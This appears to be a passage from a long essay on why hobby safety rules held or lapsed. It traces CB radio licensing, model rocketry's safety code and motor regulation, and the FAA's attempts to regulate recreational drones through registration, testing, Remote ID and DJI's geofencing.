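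The idea still had supporters two years later. Lipoff (1977), in *Transmitter Identifier Systems for CB Radio*, argued that identifiers would help with rule-breaking and with interference to television. He also proposed combining them with selective calling, which lets a user call one particular radio. This was sensible because the original proposal made buyers easier to catch and gave them no benefit in return.

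The FCC apparently never adopted the requirement, which does not appear among the changes Rosenthal recorded up to 1978. About 25 million sets were in use by then, so even a prompt decision would have left a huge number of radios without identifiers for years.

### Clubs with too few members

GAO thought the FCC was neglecting other means of persuasion. Its auditors said that publicity about penalties, education for new licence holders and the "peer group influence" of CB clubs could improve conduct for longer than a team's visit. The FCC agreed that these were useful but had no programme for using them. GAO also suggested giving each new licence holder a free, simplified copy of the rules, and the FCC was already preparing pamphlets for this purpose. The full rules were cheaper by April 1976. The cover of the FCC's *Part 95 Citizens Radio Service* (1976) gives a price of $1.50 and is decorated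 with CB slang, including a request for someone's "ten-twenty", or location.

Some clubs had tried to police the band in the 1960s, much as hams did. The most successful groups organised around a service instead. REACT, which a radio manufacturer founded in 1963, recruited volunteers to listen for emergency calls and help travellers. The FCC's rules did not allow this use until 1970, when the agency reserved Channel 9 for it. Rosenthal found that the teams of REACT and a similar group, ALERT, were well disciplined.

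CB groups were far too small to influence the whole band. REACT and ALERT had about 2,240 teams between them, and the teams that Rosenthal surveyed averaged 52 members. That implies about 116,000 volunteers, or 1% of the 12 million licence holders at the time. In a separate survey of 1,304 CB users, fewer than 6% belonged to any CB group other than a service organisation. An FCC programme to recruit the clubs would probably have been cheap and worth trying, but most CB users would never have met a club member who could correct them.

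### The rules move towards practice

From 1970 the FCC increasingly changed the rules to match what users did.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Channel 9 reserved for emergencies and help to travellers |
| 1975 | Chat removed from the list of banned uses; silence between exchanges cut from five minutes to one; nearly all channels opened to conversations between different licence holders |
| 1976 | End of a one-year attempt to reserve Channel 11 for making contact |
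| 1977 | Channels increased from 23 to 40; licence fee abolished |
| 1983 | End of individual licences |

In August 1975 the FCC took casual conversation off its list of prohibited uses but did not add it to the list of permitted ones. It had already decided that monitoring millions of sets for idle talk was impractical and that it would concentrate on offences such as excessive power, obscenity and deliberate interference. The attempt to organise Channel 11 failed for the same reason as the older rules. Users were supposed to make contact there and then move to another channel, but most stayed.

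Meanwhile the number of users kept climbing. FCC commissioner Quello (1976) put applications at about 600,000 a month and thought there might be as many as 50 million legal users within two years. Applications peaked at 990,693 in January 1977, more than all the licences in force in May 1974. Then the craze faded, and the total at the end of 1977 was between 11 and 12.5 million.

Easier licensing did reduce the estimated share of unlicensed users, from about 40% to below 10%. Rosenthal mentions this drop after describing the end of the license fee in 1977, but the survey he cites dates from September 1976. The earlier fee cut from $20 to $4 probably contributed more, along with a temporary permit that let applicants start transmitting at once under a call sign they assigned themselves.

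By late 1977, FCC staff also believed that conduct had improved, because their teams were finding fewer offenders on each visit, but they had no count to support this. There were fewer ways to break the rules now that chat was tolerated, and the novelty of talking on the radio may have been wearing off.

Police forces adapted too. Many of the 49 state police and highway patrol agencies that Rosenthal covered regarded CB as a nuisance in 1975, but by 1978, 48 of them had put CB sets in at least some of their cars. Drivers used the radios to report accidents and drunk motorists.

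The last step was licence by rule, which automatically gives everyone legal permission to operate without an application or an exam. Mayer (1982), in *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement*, reported that the FCC was waiting only for President Reagan to sign a bill that Congress had passed in August. The change seems to have followed in spring 1983, since an article on the lawsuit *American Radio Relay League, Inc. v. FCC* cites a news story from 28 April 1983 headlined "Fading CB craze signals end to licensing". CB users still need no individual licence, according to ARRL's *FCC Personal Radio Service Revisions Will Affect GMRS, FRS, CB* (2017).

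Mayer also reported that, at about the same time, the FCC planned to hand the ham exams to volunteers from the hams' own league. In each case the agency was saving itself work. The hams had an organisation that could take over admitting newcomers, but CB had none, so the FCC stopped licensing CB users. It kept its rules for the radios, including the power limits, which it could apply to a few manufacturers rather than to millions of users.

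## Why did model rocketry's safety code last?

Model rocketry's safety code probably lasted mainly because the hobby, like CB after licensing ended, has relied heavily on controlling what a few manufacturers sell. Flyers buy factory-made motors instead of mixing propellant at home, so the most dangerous step takes place in a factory. Unlike CB's ban on chat, the code also suits what its users want, because they can still fly rockets without making their own motors.

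Injuries seem to be rare, but nobody has measured how often flyers break the code.

### From the basement to the factory

Gizmodo's *The Dangerous Origins of Model Rocketry* reports that mail-order companies sold rocket kits to American children from the 1920s, long before anyone made standard motors or wrote a safety code. In the late 1950s the space race inspired many more young people to build metal rockets and mix their own propellant. The Museum of Flight's *Inspiring Rockets* describes "many unfortunate accidents" but gives no count.

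G. Harry Stine, an engineer who had worked on flight safety at the White Sands missile range, was answering questions from these young people. In 1957 he published a magazine article on rocket safety. Orville Carlisle, a Nebraska shoe salesman and fireworks hobbyist, read it and wrote to Stine about a small rocket he had developed in 1954, which used a ready-made, single-use motor. Stine thought this would solve the problem of home-made propellant, and the two men set up a company to sell the rocket. Demand soon outran production, so they turned to Vern Estes, whose father was in the fireworks business. Estes developed a machine to mass-produce the motors and then founded Estes Industries, which still dominates the hobby. Stine also founded the group that became the National Association of Rocketry (NAR).

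The early safety code did not yet depend on the new motor. *Be Smart! Be Safe!* (Stine, 1958) listed fifteen rules, nine of them about propellants, motors and explosives. The code still let teenagers make motors if they first studied the subject and found an adult to supervise. Stine told his readers that some of them had already lost a hand, and a photograph with the article shows a young man bandaged after an earlier misfire. Stine gave a reason for every rule and asked readers to follow the code whether or not they belonged to his association.

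By 1970 the code was written for flyers who bought their motors. The main rule about motors in the version Estes revised that February was to use only factory-made ones as the manufacturer recommended and never to alter or reload them. The table compares the two versions with the rules of 2024. Some of the recent rules come from *Launch Fever* (Lubliner, 2024), a set of columns by the chairman of NAR's safety committee. The others come from the *Tripoli Unified Safety Code* (2024) of the Tripoli Rocketry Association, which concentrates on larger rockets.

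| Rule | 1958 | 1970 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Home-made allowed with study and supervision | Factory-made only | Factory-made, except that Tripoli lets experienced members fly their own |
| Maximum weight | No limit | 453 grams | 1,500 grams |
| Ignition | Electrical, from a distance | Electrical, from at least 10 feet | Electrical, from at least 15 feet, or 30 for larger motors |
| Launch angle | Within 30 degrees of vertical | Same | Same |
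| Explosive warheads | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Retrieving a rocket from a power line | Not mentioned | Banned | Banned |

The weight limit has more than tripled, but the rest of the code has been fairly stable. A hobbyist who started in the mid-1960s and posts as Just Jerry recalled only four or five versions in almost forty years. The associations mostly changed the rules openly, so the changes look like revision rather than members quietly ignoring a rule until it lapsed.

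### A copy in every box

Unlike CB users, rocket buyers get their rules free. The National Association of Rocketry's *Safety Information* states that a copy comes with every kit, motor and catalogue sold in the United States. The 1970 Estes version was a first-person pledge with a line for the buyer's signature. Presumably nobody checked the signatures, but a child who signed could not easily claim ignorance, and a parent or teacher could point to the signed pledge.

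This mattered because most flyers never join a club. Estes Industries reported in *Estes Model Rocketry & Engine Information* (2012) that more than a million people a year used its products, in over 25,000 schools and youth groups. NAR had about 5,800 members in 2015, about one for every 170 Estes users. Clubs could not have taught that many newcomers the way ham clubs taught theirs.

Adults outside the hobby did much of the teaching instead. Estes Education's *Model Rocketry Safety* explains that Estes trains teachers to use the code and refers them to local NAR clubs for help, and NASA's *Model Rocket Safety* teaches students the rules. A Scout leader or science teacher who holds the launch key can enforce the code without knowing any other rocketeer, but children flying alone in a park have only the leaflet.

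### How a club code became fire law

Stine's association had no power over people outside it, but fire officials did. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, writes codes that states can adopt as law. Its code for model rockets, NFPA 1122, dates to 1968. NFPA 1127 covers high-power rockets and dates to the early 1980s, and NFPA 1125 covers the manufacture of motors for both. Many states have adopted at least one of these codes, according to Lubliner.

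Hobbyists helped write these codes. The Museum of Flight's *Stine, G. Harry (George Harry), 1928-1997* records that Stine chaired the NFPA's pyrotechnics committee and served on it for twenty years. NAR now has two members on the committee, alongside Tripoli, motor makers, fire officials and insurance experts. The leaflet in the box abridges the NFPA code in language children can follow, so flyers learn roughly the rules a fire marshal would apply.

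The National Fire Protection Association's *NFPA 1122 Code for Model Rocketry* (2026) shows how much responsibility for safety falls on manufacturers. It covers rocket design, limits on propellant and power, and the reliability of motors made commercially for the public. NAR tests new types of motor before certifying them, re-tests them periodically and collects reports of malfunctions. Tripoli can withdraw a motor's certification for safety reasons, after which nobody may fly it at a Tripoli launch. The associations can do this because they deal with only a few companies, which want to keep their customers.

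Manufacturers also gain from the arrangement, because regulators have exempted small, tested motors from rules meant for explosives. Estes lists exemptions from federal explosives and hazardous-product rules, and permission to post some motors. The company has an interest in crediting its safety record for this, as it does, but agencies have made similar judgements. An inspection at a NASA centre led the agency to notice that its explosives standard applied in full to classroom rockets. NASA (2019) then exempted them, noting that NFPA 1122 already covered the hobby.

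### Bigger rockets, more gatekeepers

The leaflet and the small factory motor would not be enough for a rocket that weighs as much as a child, so the associations limit who can fly one. Under Tripoli's code, a motor counts as high-power if its total impulse (force multiplied by the time it lasts) exceeds 160 newton-seconds or it meets certain other criteria. The largest high-power motors have 256 times that impulse.

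Adults who want to fly these rockets must earn certification, which has three levels. For Level 1, they must successfully fly a high-power rocket. *Atomic Aggies Achieve Level 1 NAR Flight Certifications* (2026) reports that ten New Mexico State University students did this at one event in February 2026. Level 2 adds a written exam, for which Tripoli has published practice quizzes, and Level 3 candidates must use written checklists. Unlike the ham radio exam, the Level 1 test requires candidates to do the dangerous activity properly in front of experienced members.

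Sellers help enforce the certification levels. Certified members of the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) can buy motors that companies may not sell to the general public, and vendors must check a buyer's level. The 2012 NAR high-power code, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Appendix B. High-Power Rocket Safety Codes*, applies the certification limit to possessing a motor as well as flying it.

At an organised launch, a range safety officer decides whether each rocket may fly. Tripoli requires inspectors to check the rocket's construction, stability, recovery system and thrust. Nobody, including the launch director, may override the officer on safety. Lubliner warns officers against "launch fever", the temptation to approve a doubtful flight because the flyer has driven a long way or the permitted flying time is running out. Unlike ham radio's observers, a range safety officer deals with people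 face to face and can stop a breach before it happens.

Insurance gives flyers another reason to comply. Landowners often refuse to lend a field without it. The National Association of Rocketry's *Insurance* describes a policy that covers up to $5 million per incident but excludes any activity that breaks the safety code. A flyer who ignores the code could therefore face a large bill, and a club that tolerates violations risks losing its field.

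Flyers of big rockets put up with all this because clubs control things they need. Wasson (2026), in *Yeah, so rockets*, describes starting with an old Estes kit for his sons, then looking for clubs because they had more space. He ended up at AirFest in Kansas, where the local club, KLOUDBusters, regularly gets federal permission for flights up to 50,000 feet. Its *2026 Launch Schedule* requires every adult flyer there to belong to NAR or Tripoli. Buyers of ready-to-fly drones, the subject of the next section, did not need clubs for space because they could take off from their own gardens.

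The gatekeepers have little influence away from the launch field, since safety officers don't inspect places like hotel rooms. In a 2023 message that HeroX reposted, NAR's president warned members about an incident involving a high-power motor at a hotel where people attending a national launch were staying.

### Home-made motors and the explosives lawsuit

NAR still distinguishes its hobby from "amateur rocketry", by which it means making one's own motors or propellant, or building rockets outside its code. The distinction protects the hobby's reputation with parents, insurers and fire officials, and it also means that injuries from home-made motors don't count as model rocketry accidents.

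Some skilled hobbyists still want to make motors, so Tripoli lets members with at least Level 2 certification fly what it calls research motors. They may not sell the motors for profit, and the usual inspections and safety distances apply. This is a stricter version of the supervised experiments that Stine allowed in 1958. It gives the people most tempted to break the rule a reason to stay in the club.

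The associations' longest fight was with the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which had included the composite propellant used in many larger hobby motors on its explosives list since 1971. In April 1994 the ATF told a motor manufacturer that the listing applied to its products, according to a summary of *Tripoli Rocketry Assoc. v. United States Bureau Of Alcohol, Tobacco And Firearms*. An ATF rule exempts motors with up to 62.5 grams of propellant, so the dispute mainly concerned bigger ones. A club president told News On 6 (2009) that flyers had to go through a rigorous permit process and accept home inspections by ATF agents.

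NAR and Tripoli, which had about 9,000 members between them, sued ATF in 2000, arguing that the propellant did not meet the legal definition of an explosive. In 2006 an appeals court ruled that ATF had never explained its classification clearly and sent the matter back to the agency. ATF reaffirmed its decision that October, and the associations challenged it again.

The rocketry groups won their lawsuit in March 2009. In *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that ATF had dismissed contrary evidence without giving a reason. The judge cancelled the propellant's classification as an explosive and said this would pose no serious threat to public health or safety. ATF could still try to reclassify it with a better explanation. That July, ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees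 and Permittees* (2009) confirmed that nobody needed a federal permit to make or buy the propellant, or motors that contained nothing else regulated. Igniters and some other products remained under federal control.

The ruling removed a federal permit but left the clubs' certification in place, so comparing accidents before and after could have shown how much the permit added to safety. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. The judge's confidence is some evidence that the permit added little, but he was ruling on the agency's reasoning and had not studied injuries.

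### What the 500 million launches leave out

NAR's main evidence for its code is that people have launched over 500 million model rockets since 1957 with almost no accidents. Estes claimed more than 325 million successful launches with its motors by 2012. Nobody watches most launches, so these totals are presumably based on the number of motors sold. They may be roughly right, but they come from an association that promotes the hobby and a company that sells the motors.

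The accident count is the weaker half of the claim because the published figures conflict. When a model rocket killed a Scout leader in California in 2015, *Mike Bentley* (rocketn00b, 2015) called it the first recorded death in the hobby's 58 years. But *Safety in Sport Rocketry* (National Association of Rocketry, 2013), a set of training slides, had already listed five deaths in ten years among people trying to retrieve rockets from power lines. The 2018 version gives four in ten years and "at least four" in fifteen. The versions may cover different periods, but nobody seems to keep a definitive list.

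According to the 2013 slides, people often overlook these electrocutions because the code prohibits the behaviour that causes them. This is an odd reason to leave them out, because deaths from breaking the code are among the most relevant evidence on whether flyers follow it.

Deaths in motor factories are missing too. Bob Kaplow, in *FFT philosophical musings self regulation*, acknowledged that making motors had caused several deaths but argued that it is not model rocketry. This distinction is reasonable for judging the safety of flyers. But moving the danger from basements to factories did not eliminate it, so a full account of the factory-made motor would include the workers who make it.

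The best independent figures are old. Lynch, Bellian and colleagues (1994), in *Model rocket engine burn injuries*, found 18 reports of burns from model rocket sets and motors in a federal injury database for 1975 to 1992. Children aged 11 to 15, who often misused the products, were most at risk. The database samples only some hospitals, so the national total was certainly higher. Even if each report represented a hundred burns, there would have been about one burn for every 60,000 launches at Estes's average rate. That rate is reassuring, but it excludes other injuries, such as the eye injuries and cuts that UC ANR's *Model Rocketry Safety* describes as typical.

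Lynch and colleagues called for age limits and better labels, but at least two states later loosened their rules. By 2012 New Jersey had lowered its minimum age for buying small motors from 21 to 14, and Rhode Island had lowered its own from 21 to 16 and dropped a permit requirement.

Flights go wrong far more often than people get hurt. In 2005 NAR reviewed 6,169 flights and found that 8.5% had failed, three-quarters of them because of the parachute or other recovery system. The club NOVAAR recorded 374 unsafe flights out of 5,092 between 2007 and 2009, and the motor failed in 54 cases, about 1% of all flights. Ham radio lacks systematic counts like these, though they measure failures rather than breaches of the code. They also come from organised launches, where someone inspects the rockets first. Backyard rockets are usually simpler, which should make them more reliable, but nobody inspects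 them.

Even a 5% failure rate over 500 million launches would have meant 25 million failures. Few people were hurt because a small paper and balsa rocket does little damage, and the rules keep people some distance away. This protection weakens as rockets get heavier. According to NAR's slides, a 40-pound rocket descending normally under its parachute carries about as much energy as a bullet from a .357 Magnum revolver. The slides describe strikes on vehicles and buildings as "too common" and include several near misses with people. The good record of high-power flying may therefore be partly due to luck, and the record of small rockets is little evidence that heavier ones are safe.

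The electrocutions also suggest that the code has limited effect on its own. The leaflet has banned retrieving rockets from power lines since at least 1970, and people have died breaking that rule. The code also bans home-made motors, but hobbyists can buy an attractive alternative, and injuries from motors appear to be rare. The comparison is imperfect because touching a power line is much more likely to kill than mishandling a small motor. But in a 1979 letter that Estes quotes, Canada's chief inspector of explosives gave a similar explanation for deregulating the hobby, writing that the motors posed no significant hazard even if people abused them.

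### New flyers and new machines

The clubs now have a modest influx of their own. In 2023 the Tripoli Rocketry Association reported a rapid increase in student members, whose insurance cost far more than their $10 annual fee. Its *News Archive* shows some tightening of the rules since then. In February 2025 Tripoli changed how members prove their certification to vendors. That June it announced changes to Level 3 certification, after asking the members who review candidates whether to require more Level 2 flights beforehand.

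School contests keep newcomers within the same system. The American Rocketry Challenge's *Rocket Motors Approved for ARC 2027* (2026) restricts teams to listed motors that NAR has certified and provides for NAR observers at qualifying flights.

Experienced members are also pressing for more freedom. Stine's 1958 code banned liquid-fuelled motors because they were too dangerous and complex for amateurs. After three years of study, Tripoli approved three demonstrations in 2024, and it later rescheduled its planned liquid-motor flights for a Kansas launch in August 2025. Tripoli is testing a supervised exception before deciding whether to change the rule. This is slower than letting members experiment, but it gives the association a chance to find problems first.

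Technology from outside the hobby may be harder for the rocketry associations to control. In 2026 a college student published a prototype of a cheap guided rocket and launcher built with consumer electronics and 3D-printed parts, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Low cost launcher and guided rocket prototype built with consumer electronics*. Rocketeers have had a rule against firing at targets since 1958, but the associations' strongest controls apply to motors. They have no similar control over electronics, printers or files that people share online.

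## Why did the model aircraft clubs' rules not carry over to drones?

The clubs' rules did not carry over to drones, mainly because people who bought camera drones did not need to join a club. Until about 2013, most people who wanted to fly radio-controlled model aircraft needed an instructor, a field and insurance, which clubs supplied. Buyers can fly a drone that steadies itself from a back garden on the day it arrives.

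The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, has since tried to replace the clubs' oversight with registration, a test and an electronic identifier. Nobody seems to have measured what share of drone flyers comply with any of these requirements. The clubs appear to have kept their customs, which suggests that the newcomers bypassed the clubs without changing them.

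### The code, the field and the insurance

The Academy of Model Aeronautics had 150,000 members in 2,500 clubs when Smithsonian magazine's *Piloting Pint-size Planes* described it. The Academy has since reported 180,000 members, 2,400 clubs and 3,000 flying fields. It wrote a national safety code and sanctioned more than 2,000 competitions a year. An old Academy benefits sheet lists $2.5 million of liability cover per accident for members, clubs and the owners of flying sites. As in rocketry, the insurance gave members some reason to follow the code. The Academy's magazine, Model Aviation (2001), printed the code with a warning that members had to follow it for the liability cover to apply.

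Clubs could teach their rules because beginners needed them. A radio-controlled aeroplane is hard to fly. Left and right seem to swap when it turns back towards the pilot, and a few seconds of confusion can destroy a model that took months to build. Instructors often linked their own transmitter to the beginner's by cable so that they could take over. Flyers also shared a small set of radio channels, and two people on the same channel could bring down an aircraft, so clubs kept track of who was using which. Before flying alone, most newcomers therefore spent weeks among people who knew the rules.

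The Academy's safety handbook acknowledges that some model aircraft flying happens on public sites with little or no formal control. Nobody seems to have counted rule breaches at club fields, so the clubs' good reputation rests on the opinions of people who dealt with them.

The FAA shared that opinion for decades. Its *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981), a short advisory, asked hobbyists to stay below 400 feet and give way to full-size aircraft. Compliance was voluntary, and the advisory noted that modellers generally "do exercise good judgement". In February 2012, Congress went further. Section 336 of that year's aviation law barred the FAA from making rules about hobby aircraft if the flyer followed the safety guidelines of a nationwide community-based organisation, for which the Academy was the obvious candidate. The FAA could still act against anyone who endangered other aircraft.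 *AC 91-57 (Cancelled)* (sUAS News, 2014) reprinted an FAA memo that treated the 1981 advisory as superseded by the new law. The FAA replaced the advisory in September 2015.

The exemption suited club members, but it provided no way to tell whether someone flying alone had ever read a club's guidelines.

### A drone that hovers by itself

In 2013, a year after Congress wrote the exemption, the Chinese manufacturer DJI released its Phantom drone in the United States, according to Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas*. The Phantom has four propellers, motion sensors and a small computer that adjusts each propeller's speed many times a second to keep the drone level. Satellite positioning holds it in place when the pilot lets go of the controls. It needs no runway because it takes off straight up. Its radio automatically avoids other people's signals,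 so nobody has to manage the channels.

Self-stabilising drones made flying easier without making a collision any less serious. Rocketry's factory-made motors had let beginners skip the hardest step, but those motors also spared them the most dangerous one. The model aircraft clubs' code assumed that pilots were watching their models, but a drone's live video let its pilot fly it far beyond where he could see it or any aircraft near it.

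Registrations give a rough idea of how many people took up flying this way. HSToday reported more than 181,000 registrations soon after the federal register opened in December 2015, about the number of members the Academy claims. The later figures in the table come from DroneXL (2022) and the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025).

| Date | Recreational registrations | Safety test certificates issued |
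|---|---|---|
| Soon after December 2015 | over 181,000 | no test yet |
| March 2022 | 529,820 | 220,891 |
| November 2025 | 371,334 | 1,226,168 |

In 2022 there were about three registered flyers for every Academy member, if the Academy's figure of 180,000 held that year. The two groups overlap because club members must register too. The Academy does not appear to publish yearly totals, so it is hard to say whether drones brought clubs any new members.

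The FAA's registration totals are unreliable. sUAS News' *American drone registration decline* (2021) compiled the agency's scattered totals and found that they fell by more than half after one rule change. The drop more likely came from the FAA no longer counting lapsed registrations than from dishonest reporting, which the article alleged. DroneXL (2026) argues that the recent totals are almost certainly too low, partly because many hobbyists don't know that they need to register.

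The number of recreational drone flyers also seems to be falling, as the number of Citizens Band users did. The FAA has counted more than 1.66 million recreational registrations since 2015, but current registrations fell by about 2,900 a month in 2025. The agency estimates that 11% fewer recreational drones were in use that year, about 1.6 million in all, and suspects that people who tried the hobby during the pandemic are dropping out.

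### What pilots report

The most widely quoted evidence of bad flying is the number of reported drone sightings near airports, which the FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* puts at more than 100 a month. The table uses quarterly counts from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*.

| Quarter | Reported sightings | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
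| October–December 2019 | 382 | 127 |
| April–June 2025 | 617 | 206 |
| July–September 2025 | 532 | 177 |
| October–December 2025 | 304 | 101 |
| January–March 2026 | 320 | 107 |
| April–June 2026 | 601 | 200 |

The near-doubling in the spring of 2026 is mostly seasonal, since the count was slightly higher in the same months of 2025. The count for the last quarter of 2025 was a fifth lower than for the last quarter of 2019. This is some evidence against the idea that conduct keeps getting worse, but pilots may have become less inclined to report drones, and the count leaves out flights that nobody notices.

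Many reported drone sightings may not involve a breach of the rules, or even a drone. In June 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight reported a possible drone on the approach to Newark, but the FAA, the FBI and local police reviewed the report and found no evidence of one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near Kennedy airport, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

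However, an Associated Press analysis found that drones were involved in nearly two-thirds of the reported near-collisions at the 30 busiest US airports in 2024, according to SAN's *Drones linked to most near midair collisions at 30 US airports*. Near San Francisco, one drone passed 300 feet from the cockpit. Drones could account for most near-collisions even if most sightings are harmless or mistaken, because airliners very rarely come close to each other. But labelling a pilot's report a near-collision does not make it more reliable. NASA, which runs a database of voluntary safety reports, warns that they are not a measured sample and that some groups are more willing to file them than others.

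Seizures are better evidence of rule-breaking. DRONELIFE reported that federal officials seized more than 50 drones near World Cup events in the first days of the tournament in June 2026. The operators appear to have been careless, with no sign of sophisticated attacks.

### How the exemption ended

The FAA's first attempt to reach people outside the clubs was the register, which opened on 21 December 2015. Owners of hobby aircraft weighing between 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and 55 pounds had to give their details and pay $5. One registration covered all their aircraft, including traditional model aeroplanes.

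John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued over the FAA's registration rule, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for him. Congress had forbidden the FAA in 2012 to make rules about model aircraft, and the judges reasoned that registration was such a rule. The exemption, designed around organised clubs, now protected everyone else as well. Congress restored registration that December through the annual defence bill, as AVweb's *NTSB Blames Drone Operator In Collision* noted at the time.

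In October 2018 Congress repealed the exemption. The new law still requires recreational flyers to follow the guidelines of a community-based organisation, so the clubs' rules did formally carry over to drones. But the law also requires all recreational flyers, whether or not they belong to a club, to keep the aircraft in sight, get permission to fly in the controlled airspace around busy airports, register and pass a safety test.

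The test, called TRUST, became available in 2021. It is free and online, and people can correct wrong answers before they receive a certificate, so it works more like a lesson than an exam of the kind ham radio operators take. In March 2022 there were 42 certificates for every 100 recreational registrations, so well over half of registered flyers had not taken it. By November 2025 there were more than three certificates per registration, but that does not show that everyone now complies, because certificates never expire while registrations do, and owners of very light drones need the test but not the registration.

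Some hobbyists do ask permission to fly near airports. According to DroneXL, the FAA's automated system approved 688,716 flight requests in the first eleven months of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. About 187,000 of them (27%) were recreational. This is a sign of compliance, although nobody knows how many flights went ahead without a request.

The FAA has had trouble judging its own enforcement, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, recommended that it find the data it would need to do so. The agency does punish people, and as in ham radio, the penalty can be the loss of a licence. In its published cases for 2025, the FAA suspended the licence of a pilot whose drone became tangled with a paraglider, and revoked another for a flight near Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida home. Commercial drone pilots must pass an exam for that licence. Recreational flyers don't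 need one, so the agency must rely on fines or prosecution to punish them.

### A number plate that police could not look up

The most ambitious replacement for oversight by club members is Remote ID, which the FAA describes as a digital number plate. The drone broadcasts its identity and position by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and people nearby can receive the signal on a phone. The FCC proposed a similar automatic identifier for CB radios.

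The FAA proposed Remote ID at the end of 2019. The final rule, issued in January 2021, dropped a plan to send the data over the internet as well, which had proved harder than expected. The rule applied first to manufacturers, who had to build the transmitter into new drones from September 2022, though the FAA was lenient for the first three months. Flyers had until September 2023, but the FAA in effect extended the deadline to March 2024 after acknowledging that many could not meet it. Flyers can comply by using a drone with a built-in transmitter, attaching a separate one, or staying within a recognised club field.

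GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that in most cases police could not use Remote ID. An officer who picked up a drone's number had to ask an FAA agent to look up the owner. The FAA had 25 such agents nationwide, who also helped with drug smuggling cases. They typically answered within 48 hours, while a consumer drone can usually stay in the air for less than an hour. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed said the wait would significantly delay a response. Tribal, state and local police knew little about Remote ID, and told GAO that the FAA had sent them nothing on how to use it.

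GAO did not study how many recreational flyers comply with the Remote ID rule, and the available figures are inconclusive. Flyers must add each drone or transmitter that broadcasts Remote ID to their registration. In 2025 they had listed an average of 1.26, according to the FAA, while those who answered its survey flew an average of about three aircraft in the regulated weight range. Non-compliance could explain some of the gap, but flyers can legally move one transmitter between several aircraft, and a model flown only at a club field doesn't need one.

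The police have since gained better access to registrations. According to GAO, the FAA had built a lookup tool by January 2026, and FAA staff showed officers how to use it at a conference in March. GAO still listed the Department of Homeland Security's own app, which the department had expected to finish by August 2025, as unfinished.

Even a perfect system would not restore the oversight that clubs provided. The FAA understandably keeps owners' names private, so a passer-by who picks up a drone's signal can learn where the drone is, and often where the pilot is standing, but not who the pilot is. Unlike ham radio operators, who have call signs, drone flyers have no way of giving each other a reputation.

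### The clubs that stayed

The old model aircraft community still has its own fields, but most registered recreational flyers rarely use them. Only recognised community organisations and schools can ask the FAA to designate areas where aircraft without Remote ID may fly, and both the aircraft and the pilot must stay inside. In the FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*, about 77% of registered recreational flyers reported making fewer than a tenth of their flights in these areas, 16% reported making at least nine-tenths there, and very few were in between.

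Model aircraft operators and drone operators fly different machines. In a survey of recreational flyers, people who called themselves model aircraft operators averaged 132 flights a year and flew about eleven fixed-wing aircraft each. Those who called themselves drone operators averaged 30 flights and rarely flew anything except a four-propeller drone. Some model flyers had objected to the word "drone" in earlier surveys, and the FAA concluded that the groups are "functionally different". Only about a quarter of those invited to take the survey answered, and all of them had registered, so people who ignore the rules are probably missing.

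Drone operators never acquired the club members' beliefs about the rules. The members themselves probably revised those beliefs very little when a stranger flew over a stadium, because they still fly at marked fields among people who know them. This pattern is hard to explain as simple erosion, in which newcomers crowd a group until its members stop expecting good behaviour from each other.

The clubs now also bear some of the consequences of other people's conduct. Their members had a better claim to the 2012 exemption than other flyers did, but lost it along with everyone else. They must register, take the test, and either fit transmitters to their aircraft or fly only at the club field.

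### Flight limits written into the software

While Congress and the courts argued, DJI built some of the missing restraint into its products, starting with a voluntary system of flight limits in 2013. In the later version, according to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted areas, warned the pilot when it was near one, and would not fly into it. This technique, called geofencing, did not depend on the pilot having read any rules, so it suited customers who had never been to a club.

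DJI's system for warning pilots about restricted airspace could miss changes in the restrictions. In September 2017 a DJI Phantom 4 hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, New York, and caused minor damage. Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Black Hawk/Drone Collision* reported that the operator had flown the drone 2.5 miles away, far out of sight, into an area under a temporary ban. He knew that helicopters often flew there, but federal investigators found that he did not know the rules well enough. They also found that DJI's system had not warned him about the ban, according to Claims Journal's *Drone's Ease Piercing New York 'No-Fly' Zone Underscores Risks* (2017).

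On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights into restricted areas in the United States, and its apps now show a warning that the pilot can dismiss. It had made the same change in several European countries a year earlier. DJI (2025) argued that there were few formal rules for drones when it began geofencing, and that national regulators now publish their own maps and hold the operator responsible. Newsshooter reported that the company also insisted geofencing had always been an educational tool and not a means of enforcement.

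DJI's argument has some merit, since a private company's map is an odd place for public law, and a rigid block can stop a pilot who has permission to fly. But DJI also said that Remote ID makes detection and enforcement much easier, and only seven months earlier GAO had found that local police barely knew how to use it.

Four days before the change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. Peter Akemann launched it from the top of a Santa Monica car park on 9 January to look at damage from the Palisades Fire, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The FAA had banned drones from the area. He flew it at least 2,500 metres, lost sight of it, and hit a Canadian "Super Scooper" water bomber carrying two people. The collision left a hole of about three by six inches in the wing. The crew landed safely,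 but the plane was out of action during one of the worst fires in the city's history.

The dates rule out DJI's decision as a cause of the crash. Akemann's lawyers told NBC Los Angeles that he had relied on the geofencing and that it had failed. If so, the system had missed a temporary ban for the second time. A judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, citing the need to deter others, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025).

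AIN (2025) reported that his drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro. With its standard battery, that model weighs just under 250 grams, so a hobbyist doesn't have to register it or use Remote ID, which is compulsory only for drones that need registration. The threshold makes sense as a rough measure of danger to people on the ground, but this drone still put a firefighting plane out of service.

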